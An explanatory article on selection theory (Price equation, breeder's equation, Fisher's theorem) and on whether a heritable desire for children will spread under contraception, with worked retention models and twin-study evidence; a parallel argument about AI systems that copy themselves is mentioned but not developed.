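# Evolutionary arguments about which traits persist under reproductive choice, and their limits as analogies for AI and human values

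## How selection changes a population

Natural selection makes a trait more common when individuals who have it leave more offspring than others do, and those offspring tend to have it too. A trait is any feature in which individuals differ, including behaviours, dispositions and values as well as height or eye colour. Biologists developed the theory for plants and animals, but its logic can also apply to human decisions about having children. A common argument holds that where contraception lets people choose how many children to have, those who want children will have more than those who do not. Since children take after their parents, the argument goes, the wish for children will spread until most people have it. A parallel argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that the systems best at getting themselves copied will come to outnumber the rest.

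Both arguments rely on a body of theory short enough to set out in full. Most disputes about the arguments depend on how large a few quantities in that theory are and whether they stay the same for long.

### Lewontin's conditions

The most cited summary comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
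2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring or copies an individual leaves relative to others, not its health or merit.

The third principle, as worded here, requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is stronger than necessary. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives a counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall people have more children in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if tall people have lost their advantage by then. Lewontin's later versions require the trait, rather than fitness, to be heritable.

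Lewontin's principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance. He noted that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or because of culture. The principles also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. People who want few children could likewise become a smaller share of the population without anyone taking anything from them.

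Speed of reproduction can matter as much as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Both types leave exactly two offspring each, yet A multiplies by 2 per day and B by only about 1.41. The human equivalent is a line of people who have three children at 25 beside a line who have three at 35. (Below replacement fertility, the roughly 2.1 children per woman at which a low-mortality population holds steady, the effect reverses, because the early line goes through its shrinking generations faster.)

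Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection has acted on a trait only if differences in the trait helped to cause differences in reproduction. A trait may also become more common by luck, or because it tends to accompany another trait that leads people to have more children. This matters for any claim about wanting children. If people who want children also tend to be, say, more religious or less cautious, it is impossible to tell from a count of births alone which of these characteristics is responsible. A forecast based on the wrong one will fail once the characteristics no longer occur together.

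### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions give no amounts. For those the standard tool is an equation that Price (1970) published in a two-page note. Let z be the value of a trait in a parent. Let w be the parent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so that w averages 1. Let Δz be the difference between the average value of the trait among the parent's offspring and the parent's own value. Then, in the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses:

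**change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

E is the average over all parents. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The mean of the trait changes by the extent to which the trait goes along with having more offspring, plus the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

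The parents' mean is E(z). The offspring's mean is E(w(z + Δz)), since a parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice. The difference is E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms sum to the covariance of w and z.

Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term. The selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so it is zero if everyone has the same trait value or if the trait has no overall association with reproduction. The transmission term covers everything that makes offspring differ on average from their parents, including mutation and changes in the environment.

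A trait can fail to spread even when people who have it have three times as many children, if enough of those children grow up without it. Suppose half of a population has the trait, scored as 1, and half does not, scored as 0. Those with the trait have three children each, the others have one, and each child counts towards a single parent. The average is two children, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, and the covariance between fitness and score is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If all children copy their parents, the transmission term is zero and the trait goes from 50% of the population to 75% in one generation. If instead one in three of the first group's children grow up without the trait, and nobody else's children acquire it, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−1/3) = −0.25 and the trait stays at 50%.

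Godfrey-Smith discusses a related case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more offspring, and rich parents have richer offspring than poor parents do (the slope of offspring's wealth on parents' wealth is 0.74). But offspring tend to be slightly poorer than their parents, and the population looks the same in every generation. A population can also stay the same under stabilising selection, in which individuals near the middle of the range do best, or when the tall individuals who have many offspring are not the ones who have tall offspring. These are toy examples, as Godfrey-Smith says of two of them, but they show that a population can have variation, differences in fitness and heredity and still not change.

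The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly this. Here the equation is most useful for checking arguments. Anyone who reasons from birth rates alone has supplied only the first term and is assuming a value for the second.

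Price's equation also applies outside genetics. Price's example was a course in which a student's chance of passing depends on IQ. If IQs do not change during the course, the equation's covariance term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and the students who finish.

### The breeder's equation and Fisher's theorem

Two older results follow from the Price equation with added assumptions. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, sets out the steps.

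The covariance of fitness with the trait overstates what reaches the next generation. Very tall parents owe some of their height to good food, which their children do not inherit, and they usually have less extreme mates. Geneticists therefore use the breeding value, g, which is the part of an individual's trait that it passes on to offspring. When g replaces z, the transmission term no longer includes the expected difference between parent and child, so ignoring that term is more reasonable. The response to selection is then R = Cov(w, g).

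Suppose also that an individual's genes for the trait affect its fitness only through the trait itself, and that the effect is linear. Then Cov(w, g) equals Cov(w, z) multiplied by Var(g)/Var(z), where Var is the variance. This is the breeder's equation:

**R = h²S**

R is the change in the trait's mean from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is Cov(w, z). It equals the average of the trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the plain average of their generation. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to genetic differences. Narrow-sense heritability, written h², includes only additive effects, in which a gene variant adds the same amount whatever other genes accompany it.

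Family size is a convenient example because it is nearly the same as fitness. Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, note that where few children die, the number of children a person has is a ready but imperfect measure of reproductive success. Using that measure, the selection differential, which is the trait's covariance with relative fitness, equals the variance in the number of children divided by the mean. If people average 1.5 children, with a variance of 1.5, the selection differential is 1.5/1.5 = 1 child.

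Forty women will do to make this concrete. Eleven have no children, nine have one, twelve have two, five have three and three have four. That is 60 children, or 1.5 per woman, and the variance is 1.5. Now ask the 60 children how many children their mother had. Their answers average 2.5, because large families supply more of the people who answer and the childless women supply none. The next generation comes from families one child larger than the average woman's, and that one child is S. (The men's family sizes should have the same spread, since half of each child's genes come from the father.)

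Heritability (h²) determines how much of the extra child carries over to the next generation's average. At h² = 0.2, the average rises by 0.2 children, from 1.5 to 1.7. At h² = 0.05, it rises by only 0.05, to 1.55. These values illustrate the effect of heritability, though the twin studies in Mills and Tropf's review mostly give higher ones. If S and h² stayed fixed, the average would reach the replacement level of 2.1 in three generations in the first case and twelve in the second, or roughly 90 and 360 years.

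The calculation assumes an unchanged environment, which is a strong assumption for family size because the environment may well change. If more expensive housing reduced every family by 0.3 children while selection added 0.2, the average would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, and the totals would show no sign of selection. Mills and Tropf similarly warn that the cultural and environmental factors behind much of today's selection on humans change very fast, and that only selection that keeps one direction over many generations produces significant genetic change. The calculation also assumes additive inheritance. When the effect of a gene depends on which other genes are present, breeding values shift as gene frequencies shift. Queller observes that for this reason one cannot simply apply the breeder's equation repeatedly, which makes it a tool for short-term prediction.

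Fisher's theorem, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, follows when the trait is fitness itself. In the discrete-generation form that Queller derives, selection raises mean fitness in each generation by the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. In the example above, a heritability of 0.2 means an additive variance of 0.3, and 0.3/1.5 is again 0.2 children. A variance cannot be negative, so selection can never lower mean fitness. Fisher compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics, and it may be the source of the impression that evolution guarantees that whatever reproduces best will win.

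Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change in fitness that is due to selection, with everything else held constant. Fisher classed all other influences as changes in the environment, including those that selection itself causes. Queller gives the sex ratio as an example. When there are more females than males, mothers who produce sons do well, but as more mothers produce sons, males face more competitors and the advantage shrinks. Selection thus improves a population's fit to recent conditions, which may already have changed. Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase."

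Mutation weakens the guarantee further. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives Fisher's result for a population without mutation and then adds mutation. A very fit type can lose out to a less fertile one if most of its offspring mutate into something worse while its rival's offspring mutate harmlessly. Experiments on virus evolution support this. A trait that does not copy well may therefore produce the most offspring now without leading to the most descendants later.

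### What parents pass on, and who else passes it on

"Having children" can refer to a behaviour, a disposition or a value. Births are behaviour, or the result of it. Dispositions underlie the behaviour and are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as being charmed by infants or careless with contraception. A value is something a person holds to be good, such as a large family.

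The number of children people have doesn't always reflect how many they want. Carelessness leads to many births where contraception takes daily attention, but to few where a doctor can fit an implant that lasts for years. A couple who prize large families may have only one child because they met at forty. Mills and Tropf say that genes can influence fertility either directly through biology or through the temperament and personality that underlie people's decisions. A finding that family size is heritable could therefore reflect the inheritance of quite different dispositions, and it is not yet evidence that anyone inherits a value.

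In vertical transmission, parents pass a trait to their children through genes or upbringing. Mills and Tropf cite research on how parents hand down values, preferences and attitudes along with contraceptive knowledge. Horizontal transmission occurs when people adopt a trait from someone other than their parents. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reserve "horizontal" for transmission within a generation and use "oblique" for learning from older people who are not one's parents, such as teachers. Here "horizontal" covers both, because neither depends on how many children the source has.

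When traits pass only from parents to children (vertical transmission), a trait can spread only if its bearers reproduce. Horizontal transmission, in which people adopt traits from others who are not their parents, removes this limit. A teacher with no children can pass on a preference for small families to hundreds of pupils, and most of a couple's eight children can adopt their classmates' habits. In the Price equation, such adoptions fall into the transmission term, where they can add to the effect of selection or cancel it. Heritability, defined as the share of a trait's variation due to genetic differences, does not measure these adoptions. For traits that spread by upbringing and imitation, the relevant figure is the slope Godfrey-Smith uses, which measures how much of a difference between parents reappears between their children, whatever the cause. This slope equals narrow-sense heritability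 under ordinary genetic inheritance, but under cultural inheritance it could be negative if children react against their parents.

### The general argument

The argument that a trait will take over has the following form. "Individuals" can be people or anything else that reproduces or gets copied.

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in the trait.
2. **Reproductive advantage.** Individuals with the trait leave more surviving offspring or copies than those without it, and they do so at least partly because of the trait.
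3. **Resemblance.** The offspring of individuals with the trait are more likely to have it than the offspring of others.
4. **No offsetting change.** Losses of the trait between one generation and the next, whether because offspring abandon it, because they adopt an alternative from others or because someone chooses a different trait for them, do not cancel the gain from reproduction.
5. **Persistence.** The first four premises go on holding for many generations. The environment does not remove the advantage, the advantage does not fade as the trait becomes common, and nobody who sees the process coming acts to change it.

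*Conclusion:* the trait spreads until nearly every individual has it.

The first four premises imply that the trait becomes more common over one generation, and the Price equation gives the size of the increase. The fifth premise is also needed to show that the trait takes over the population.

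## The argument that people who want children will take over

Ronald Fisher applied the theory of selection to family planning in 1930. He noted that people differ widely in temperament, so that some welcomed contraception while others would have felt disgraced to let money decide how many children they had. He thought that in a country where few children died, such feelings influenced who left descendants more than survival did. About 7% of British infants died in their first year, and he estimated that doubling that rate would matter only a third as much as the difference between having three children and four. Fisher therefore expected moral aversion to birth control to spread. He also expected economic ambition to weaken, because ambitious parents have a reason to keep their families small.

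He thought the change could be fast. Suppose 3% of a population belongs to a strain that has twice as many children as the rest. After five generations the two strains are equal in number, and after ten the more fertile strain makes up 97%. The arithmetic is correct, since five doublings multiply the ratio between the strains by 32. But the example assumes that each strain passes on its fertility unchanged, and people from large families often marry people from small ones.

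Fisher also believed that something similar had happened in the ancient world. Plato and Aristotle recommended abortion, but several centuries later both pagan and Christian writers condemned it. Fisher took this as evidence that the families most willing to limit how many children they had left fewer descendants. But persuasion could have caused the same change, and the opinions of ancient moralists don't show how many children people had.

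Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, looked much further ahead in *The Next Million Years* (1952). Time's notice of the book, *Million-Year Prophecy*, calls its method "social physics". Darwin chose a million years because he estimated that an average animal species lasts about that long without major change. According to Time, he expected the human population to grow despite every attempt to control it, until starvation stopped the growth.

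Darwin (1953), in *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, restated the book's argument about instincts in reply to a critic who expected voluntary family planning to settle the matter. Natural selection gave the higher animals a sexual instinct, which produces offspring, and a parental instinct, which keeps the offspring alive. Neither requires an animal to want offspring in advance. Contraception lets people satisfy the sexual instinct without having children, and for many people one or two children satisfy the parental instinct. But people also have a direct wish for children, which varies greatly in strength. Those who have it most strongly will presumably have the most children, so the wish will become more common. Darwin thought it would probably take the form "It is time for me to have another child". He feared that it might become as strong as sexual desire is now, but considered this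 unlikely because a much smaller change would be enough to keep up the population.

Darwin called the argument "thermodynamic", meaning that it relied on general principle rather than immediate experience, and said that it applied only thousands of years ahead. He also said it would fail if contraception did not make families smaller, because there would then be no new selection for the wish for children. He thought the United States in 1953, in the middle of its baby boom, might be such a case.

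The ecologist Garrett Hardin brought the argument to a wide audience in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. The essay is about shared resources that people overuse because each user gains from taking more while everyone shares the harm. Hardin counted the freedom to have children among the causes of overuse. He argued against relying on appeals to conscience to limit births, because some people respond to them more than others. Those who ignore the appeals will have more children, and if their children take after them, each generation will contain a smaller share of people whom the appeals can move. Hardin credited this point to a talk that Charles Galton Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandson, gave on the centennial of *On the Origin of Species*. He thought it held whether children acquired the attitude through genes or upbringing. He concluded that only restrictions that people agree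 to impose on one another would work.

Darwin expected the desire for children to grow stronger, while Hardin expected responsiveness to moral appeals for smaller families to disappear. The same person can have both traits, since a conscientious person may badly want four children but stop at two. Horizontal transmission is also a bigger problem for Hardin's argument, because each new generation hears the appeal from teachers and newspapers.

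### What contraception changes

Before reliable contraception, most couples who had regular sex had children whether they wanted them or not. A stronger wish for children made little difference to the number born, so selection on that wish was weak. Selection could still act on sexual desire, on fecundity (the physical capacity to have children) and on how well parents kept their children alive. Once people can prevent births, a couple with strong sexual desire and no wish for children may have none. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and the wish for children rises from near zero, while the covariance between fitness and sexual desire falls.

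This also helps explain why family size became more heritable as birth rates fell. Selection tends to remove genetic variation in traits closely tied to reproduction, because the less fertile variants disappear. Family size should therefore be barely heritable, and before the twentieth century it apparently was. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that the changes behind the fall in birth rates caused existing genetic differences to affect family size in new ways. For example, a variant that made people fonder of infants might have had no effect on family size in 1750 but a noticeable one in 1950. Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins by Kohler and colleagues, in which the heritability of women's family size was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling.

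Contraception exposes many traits to selection besides the wish for children. *Fertility is going to go up* (Collins, 2013) gives several examples involving the contraceptive pill. A woman with access to the pill may or may not want children, want to control when she becomes pregnant, remember to take the pill as instructed, or tolerate its side effects. The pill may also work less well in her body than in others. Differences in any of these would affect how many children she has. Darwin had earlier identified religion as another route. He expected a cheap pill to strengthen any religion that forbade it, because its followers would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' faith.

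Genetic studies suggest that selection still acts on several of these routes. The review *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a 2023 search through the genomes of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 regions associated with family size or childlessness. The regions relate to age at puberty, age at first birth, sex hormones, endometriosis and age at menopause. Several of these concern the physical ability to have children rather than the desire for them, perhaps because people who postpone having children run into biological limits.

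Schooling is also linked to when people have children and how many they have. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, which uses UK Biobank data from several hundred thousand people, reports a genetic correlation of −0.35 between education and number of children, and one of 0.81 between education and age at first birth. A genetic correlation measures how far the gene variants associated with one trait are also associated with another, so people with more of the variants linked to longer schooling tend to have fewer children and have them later. If long courses of study cause the delay, universities could reduce selection against these variants by making it easier for students to have children, without changing how much anyone wants a family.

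### Whether family size is heritable

Fisher's own evidence came from a thousand mothers and daughters in the British peerage. Daughters from one-child families had 2.97 children on average, and daughters from families of twelve or more had 6.44. Daughters had, on average, 0.21 more children for each additional child their mothers had. A mother supplies half of her daughter's genes, so Fisher doubled the figure and concluded that about 40% of the variation in number of children was heritable.

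Fisher knew that aristocratic families pass on religion, money and marriage habits as well as genes, so he also compared granddaughters with their paternal grandmothers. The slope was 0.11, about half the slope across one generation, as expected if the influence is genetic. But a family tradition would produce the same pattern if it lost about half its influence each generation, for instance because children married into families with other habits.

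In modern data, people from large families have more than their share of children. Collins and Page cite Murphy and Knudsen's study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, in which people with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of the group but had 15.1% of its children by the end of 1994. The oldest were only 26 by then, so the figure partly reflects who has children early.

Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike in family size, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. A review of this work, *The Biodemography of Fertility*, gives heritabilities for women's number of children from 0.24 (Swedes born 1915–1929) to 0.43 (Danes born 1880–1890). For men the range is 0.24 to 0.28. Estimates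 for women's age at first birth vary far more, from 0.002 among Danes born 1931–1952 to 0.35 among Britons born 1930–1939. Estimates that vary this much apply to particular populations in particular circumstances, so forecasters cannot safely assume they will hold for a century.

The closest evidence on the wish for children itself comes from a study of Americans by Rodgers and Doughty, which Collins and Page also cite. The study found a median heritability of 0.33 for family size and values between 0.24 and 0.76 for the number of children people desired, considered ideal or expected to have. These results give some support to Darwin's premise, although a person's stated ideal may reflect health, income or a partner's views as well as instinct.

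Tropf, Stulp, Barban and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, point out that the twin method assumes identical twins are treated no more alike than fraternal twins. If identical twins copy each other's decisions more, the method counts the copying as heredity. Twin samples also contain no only children, so they leave out many of the low-fertility families that matter most here. The tendency to have fraternal twins is also genetic, which could make their families unusual.

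Evidence on childlessness makes a general inherited wish for children seem less likely to be the main cause. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* compares 3,612 pairs of twins with an average age of 58. The correlations below are for an underlying tendency towards childlessness, inferred from which twins had children.

| Twin pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
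|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, female | 513 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| Fraternal, female | 814 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Identical, male | 513 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| Fraternal, male | 549 | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.35 |
| Opposite sex | 1,223 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.09 |

Identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, as expected if genes matter. Doubling the difference gives rough heritabilities of 0.36 for women and 0.66 for men, though the estimates are imprecise and the best-fitting model treats the two sexes as equal. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a brother and sister who grew up together do not resemble each other at all in whether they become parents. If families passed on a general liking for children, by genes or by example, they should show some resemblance. The genes that matter may instead affect traits that differ between the sexes, such as a woman's fecundity or a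 man's success in finding a partner.

Genome-wide studies avoid the assumptions about twins by measuring whether unrelated people who share more of the common gene variants also have more similar numbers of children. Their heritability estimates should be lower than those from twins because they miss rare variants, and perhaps also because some of the resemblance between twins was never genetic. *Genome-Wide Association Study of Parity in Bangladeshi Women* gives a heritability of 0.149 for number of children, about half the midpoint of the twin range. The standard error is 0.24, so the result is compatible with no heritability and with a higher heritability than the twin studies report.

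According to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a 2016 analysis of 343,072 people found only three main regions of the genome associated with number of children. If it takes a sample this large to find any, the effect of a single variant must be very small. There is no single gene for wanting children that could sweep through the population, so selection would have to shift a great many variants slightly.

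### Whether small families do better in the long run

Even if family size were strongly heritable, large families would not become more common if the children raised in them went on to have too few children of their own. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six, and the two may become rich enough to have more children between them than the six do. On this view, people who have fewer children can end up with more descendants. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan developed a rival view, that people evolved to seek status for their children because status used to bring survival and large families. Status no longer does this, but people still seek it for their children.

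*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested these ideas with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009. They compared the original group first by the size of the family each person grew up in, and then by how many children each person had.

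Small families did raise the status of descendants. Cohort members from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to attend university, and they earned more. The advantage was largest in families that already had high status. A small advantage remained among the original parents' great-grandchildren, but by then family size explained only 0.3% of the variation in education.

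Having descendants who were more successful did not lead to having more descendants. To measure long-term reproductive success, Goodman and her coauthors estimated how many children each living descendant would still have, weighted that number by the share of genes the descendant had in common with the cohort member, and summed the results. This total correlated at 0.84 with the number of children a person had. Part of the correlation is automatic, since childless people have no descendants. The better evidence is that the total rose in an almost straight line across the whole range of family sizes, for high-status and low-status families alike, in a population that averaged 1.7 children each. If moderate-sized families did best, the line would bend down, or at least flatten, at large family sizes.

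The finding fits earlier studies that followed families for a shorter time, and it is strong evidence that large families have a reproductive advantage in a rich country. But it covers one region of a peaceful welfare state in which nearly all children survived. Inherited wealth might still save a family line in a famine or a war, which no Swedish register from this period could show. Darwin doubted that it would, because he thought greater numbers would themselves be an advantage in times of disorder.

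The same data give less support to the heredity premise. Goodman and colleagues found that people from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, after adjusting for social position and other early circumstances. The confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.11) includes zero. Yet *The Biodemography of Fertility* gives a heritability of 0.24 for Swedes of the same birth years. Higher mortality among children from large families accounts for some of the discrepancy, and the adjustment for social position may remove some real inheritance. A more general explanation is that twins belong to one generation and face similar circumstances, while parents and children may not. Whatever led a couple to have eight children in 1915 may have had little influence on a daughter deciding in 1945. In that case, a heritability estimated from twins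 can overstate how much of the difference between parents reappears in their children.

### Collins and Page's projection

Collins and Page calculated how heritable family size would affect the world's population by 2100. They started from the model the United Nations used for its 2017 projections. In that model, a country's fertility falls below replacement and then drifts towards a long-term average, which forecasters estimated from the 21 countries that had reached this stage. Collins and Page removed the average and let selection raise fertility instead.

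Their rule applies the breeder's equation in five-year steps. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the selection differential is one child, as it was for the forty women in the earlier example. With a heritability of 0.3, the middle of the range they found in the literature, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. They counted six steps to a generation, so it rises by 0.05 children per step. Over the seventeen steps from 2010–15 to 2095–2100, fertility would rise by about 0.85 children in a country where it had already finished declining.

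| Median projection | UN-style baseline | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | about 800 million |

The two models give nearly the same results for Africa, where most countries had not yet reached the stage at which the new rule applies. In the model with heritable fertility, the chance that the world's population stops growing this century is below 5%. Growth continues afterwards because the rule has no upper limit.

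Most of this follows from two inputs, the heritability of fertility and the assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution. If heritability were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the gain by the end of the century would be about 0.43 children, and European fertility would end near 2.0, just short of replacement. In a society where most couples have exactly two children, family sizes vary less than the Poisson assumption implies, so selection has a smaller effect. The model also assumes that a heritability measured within one generation holds between generations, which the Swedish data give reason to doubt. The projection is best read as an estimate of how much selection could add to fertility if the twin figures are right and nothing else changes it.

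Collins and Page concede much of this. They call their forecast "not a definitive declaration" of the future and say it assumes no new shocks or lifestyles that would reduce fertility. They accept that such shocks are plausible, citing new medical technologies, robots that change people's working lives, and virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. They also accept that a steady supply of new lifestyles, spreading from person to person, could keep fertility low indefinitely. They reply that the growing part of the population has kept having children despite careers, high incomes and nearly perfect control over births. To reduce fertility further, a new influence would have to be different in kind from those these people have already withstood.

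That reply depends on resistance to one influence carrying over to similar ones, which it may not. For example, if a couple had three children because their religion valued large families, that doesn't show they would resist losing their religion.

The forecast did poorly in its one early test. In 2013 Collins and a coauthor, Oliver Richards, proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad recovery. Birth rates in most of those countries fell over the following decade. Collins had said at the time that further shocks might prove him wrong, and genetic change could be slowly raising fertility while other factors lower it faster. But if the theory is compatible with falling fertility, total birth rates cannot be used to test it. A better test is his prediction that fertility will recover first in groups with a history of high status, because it fell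 first in those groups.

More recent work finds the same mismatch between selection and outcomes. In September 2025, *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reported that selection strongly favours early births in women, yet women across Europe and the United States had their first child increasingly late in the later twentieth century. The study attributes the apparent lack of response to cultural, economic and social influences that can override selection. It measures selection on timing only among people who had children. Variants associated with later first births also predict childlessness, especially in women, so the full selection pressure towards early births is probably stronger than the estimate.

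Darwin would have replied that fashions in family life come and go over decades, and that a pressure that always points in one direction will eventually outweigh them. But some pressures have reversed. Collins and Page note that wealth was associated with larger families before birth rates fell and is now associated with smaller ones, at least among women.

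## When children do not follow their parents

A group can have twice as many children as its neighbours and still never become a majority, or even die out, if enough of those children copy the smaller families around them. The outcome depends on retention, the share of the group's children who keep its behaviour as adults.

### A model with two types

A hypothetical population has two types of women. High-type women have 1.5 daughters each (about three children), and low-type women have 0.7 (about one and a half children). Counting only daughters keeps the arithmetic simple, because the population holds steady when women average one daughter each. Daughters of low-type women always become low-type. Some daughters of high-type women stay high-type, and the rest become low-type.

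Suppose 60% of high-type women's daughters stay high-type. A hundred high-type women have 150 daughters, of whom 90 are high-type and 60 are low-type. The high type has shrunk by 10%, even though its members have far more children than replacement requires. The low type cannot make up the loss, because it would shrink by 30% per generation without the women it gains from the high type.

The mix settles at one high-type woman to three low-type women. If one generation has 100 high-type and 300 low-type women, the next has 90 and 270 (210 daughters of low-type mothers, plus the 60 who switched). Both types have shrunk by 10%, so the high type is still 25% of the population, and the same happens in every later generation.

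If the high type starts out rarer than this, its share of the population rises while its numbers fall. For example, if 100 women in 1,000 are high-type, the next generation has 90 high-type women out of 780, and their share rises from 10% to 11.5%. Anyone who looked only at shares would think the high type was taking over.

More generally, let r be retention, and let H and L be the number of daughters that high-type and low-type women have. A high-type woman leaves rH high-type daughters. If rH is greater than L, the high type's long-run share of the population is

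**(rH − L) / (H − L)**

and if it is smaller, the share falls towards zero. With 1.5 and 0.7 daughters, the results are as follows.

| Retention | High-type daughters per high-type woman | Long-run population change per generation | Long-run high-type share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | −30% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.9 | −10% | 25% |
| 67% | 1.0 | none | 37.5% |
| 80% | 1.2 | +20% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 1.5 | +50% | 100% |

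The population grows only if retention is above two-thirds. The high type becomes a majority only if retention is above about 73%, and it becomes the whole population only if every daughter of a high-type woman stays high-type. At 80% retention, the population grows by a fifth in each generation, but three women in eight are always low-type because some daughters of high-type women keep becoming low-type.

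Converts can greatly reduce the retention needed for growth. If one in ten daughters of low-type women became high-type, the population would grow at 60% retention, though only by about 1% per generation.

The model treats a woman who switches as no different from any other low-type woman. This assumption fits religious membership or upbringing better than genes. A woman who inherits a fondness for infants but has only one child can still pass on the genes for it, and her daughter may have four children. Switching therefore does less to stop a genetic trait than a cultural one.

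### Why higher fertility need not bring growth

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) published a general version of this model in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They were replying to Collins and Page, and to others who expected selection to end population decline, and they give two reasons why it might not.

A high-fertility type can decline if too few children keep their parents' behaviour. If nobody converts to the type, it declines whenever retention (the share of daughters who stay) multiplied by daughters per woman is less than one. This holds even if retention and fertility vary over time, as long as their product stays below one. The type can also decline when there are converts. In one of the paper's examples, high-type women have 1.2 daughters and low-type women have 0.33. Of the high-type women's daughters, 80% stay,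 and 25% of the low-type women's daughters convert. These rates imply that the high type eventually makes up about three-quarters of a population that shrinks by about 1% per generation.

A correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes does not show that a population will grow. In the model with 60% retention, daughters of high-type women have 1.18 daughters on average, while daughters of low-type women have 0.7. For each extra daughter a mother has, her own daughters average 0.6 more daughters each. This slope is nearly three times the one Fisher found in the peerage, yet the population shrinks. Arenberg and colleagues call inferring growth from such correlations "the key error in this literature".

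Their other reason is that a group can have more children than everyone else and still have too few to replace itself. To see where high-fertility populations are heading, they used the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview women in developing countries. They compared how many children women had by age 30 in 48 countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. The number fell in all but two countries between women born in the early 1950s and women born in the late 1980s. Some of these women may have been postponing births, but they found similar declines at later ages among women old enough to compare.

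They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region (north or south), rural or urban residence, whether they were Muslim, and whether they had any education. Fertility fell in all 16. In the United States, women who attended religious services had more children than those who did not, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

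These data show that high fertility is seldom permanent, but they don't show that it will fall below replacement everywhere. A drop from five children to three still leaves a growing population. The categories are also so broad that a sect of 50,000 people with seven children per family would not noticeably change the average for rural southern India, and the takeover argument requires only one such group to last.

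### Whether low fertility can last

In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) asked what would keep fertility low. They treated the fall in birth rates as the spread of new lifestyles that go with small families. Their models separate a person's preference, which makes a lifestyle more or less attractive, from the lifestyle the person adopts. Children get their preferences from their parents but can also pick up lifestyles from other people. According to the review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80% of people in the models start with a preference for low fertility.

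In the first model, parents pass on their preferences faithfully. The low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly at first, because most people are open to it and can copy it from their peers. But those who adopt it have fewer children, so their preference becomes rarer, while people who resist it pass their resistance on to more children, and high fertility eventually returns and becomes dominant.

The other model allows new low-fertility lifestyles to keep appearing. Descendants of people who rejected one such lifestyle may adopt the next. For example, a couple may reject city life and have five children on a farm, but their daughter may train as a surgeon and have one child. Kolk and his coauthors concluded that low fertility can last only if new lifestyles of this kind keep appearing at a high rate.

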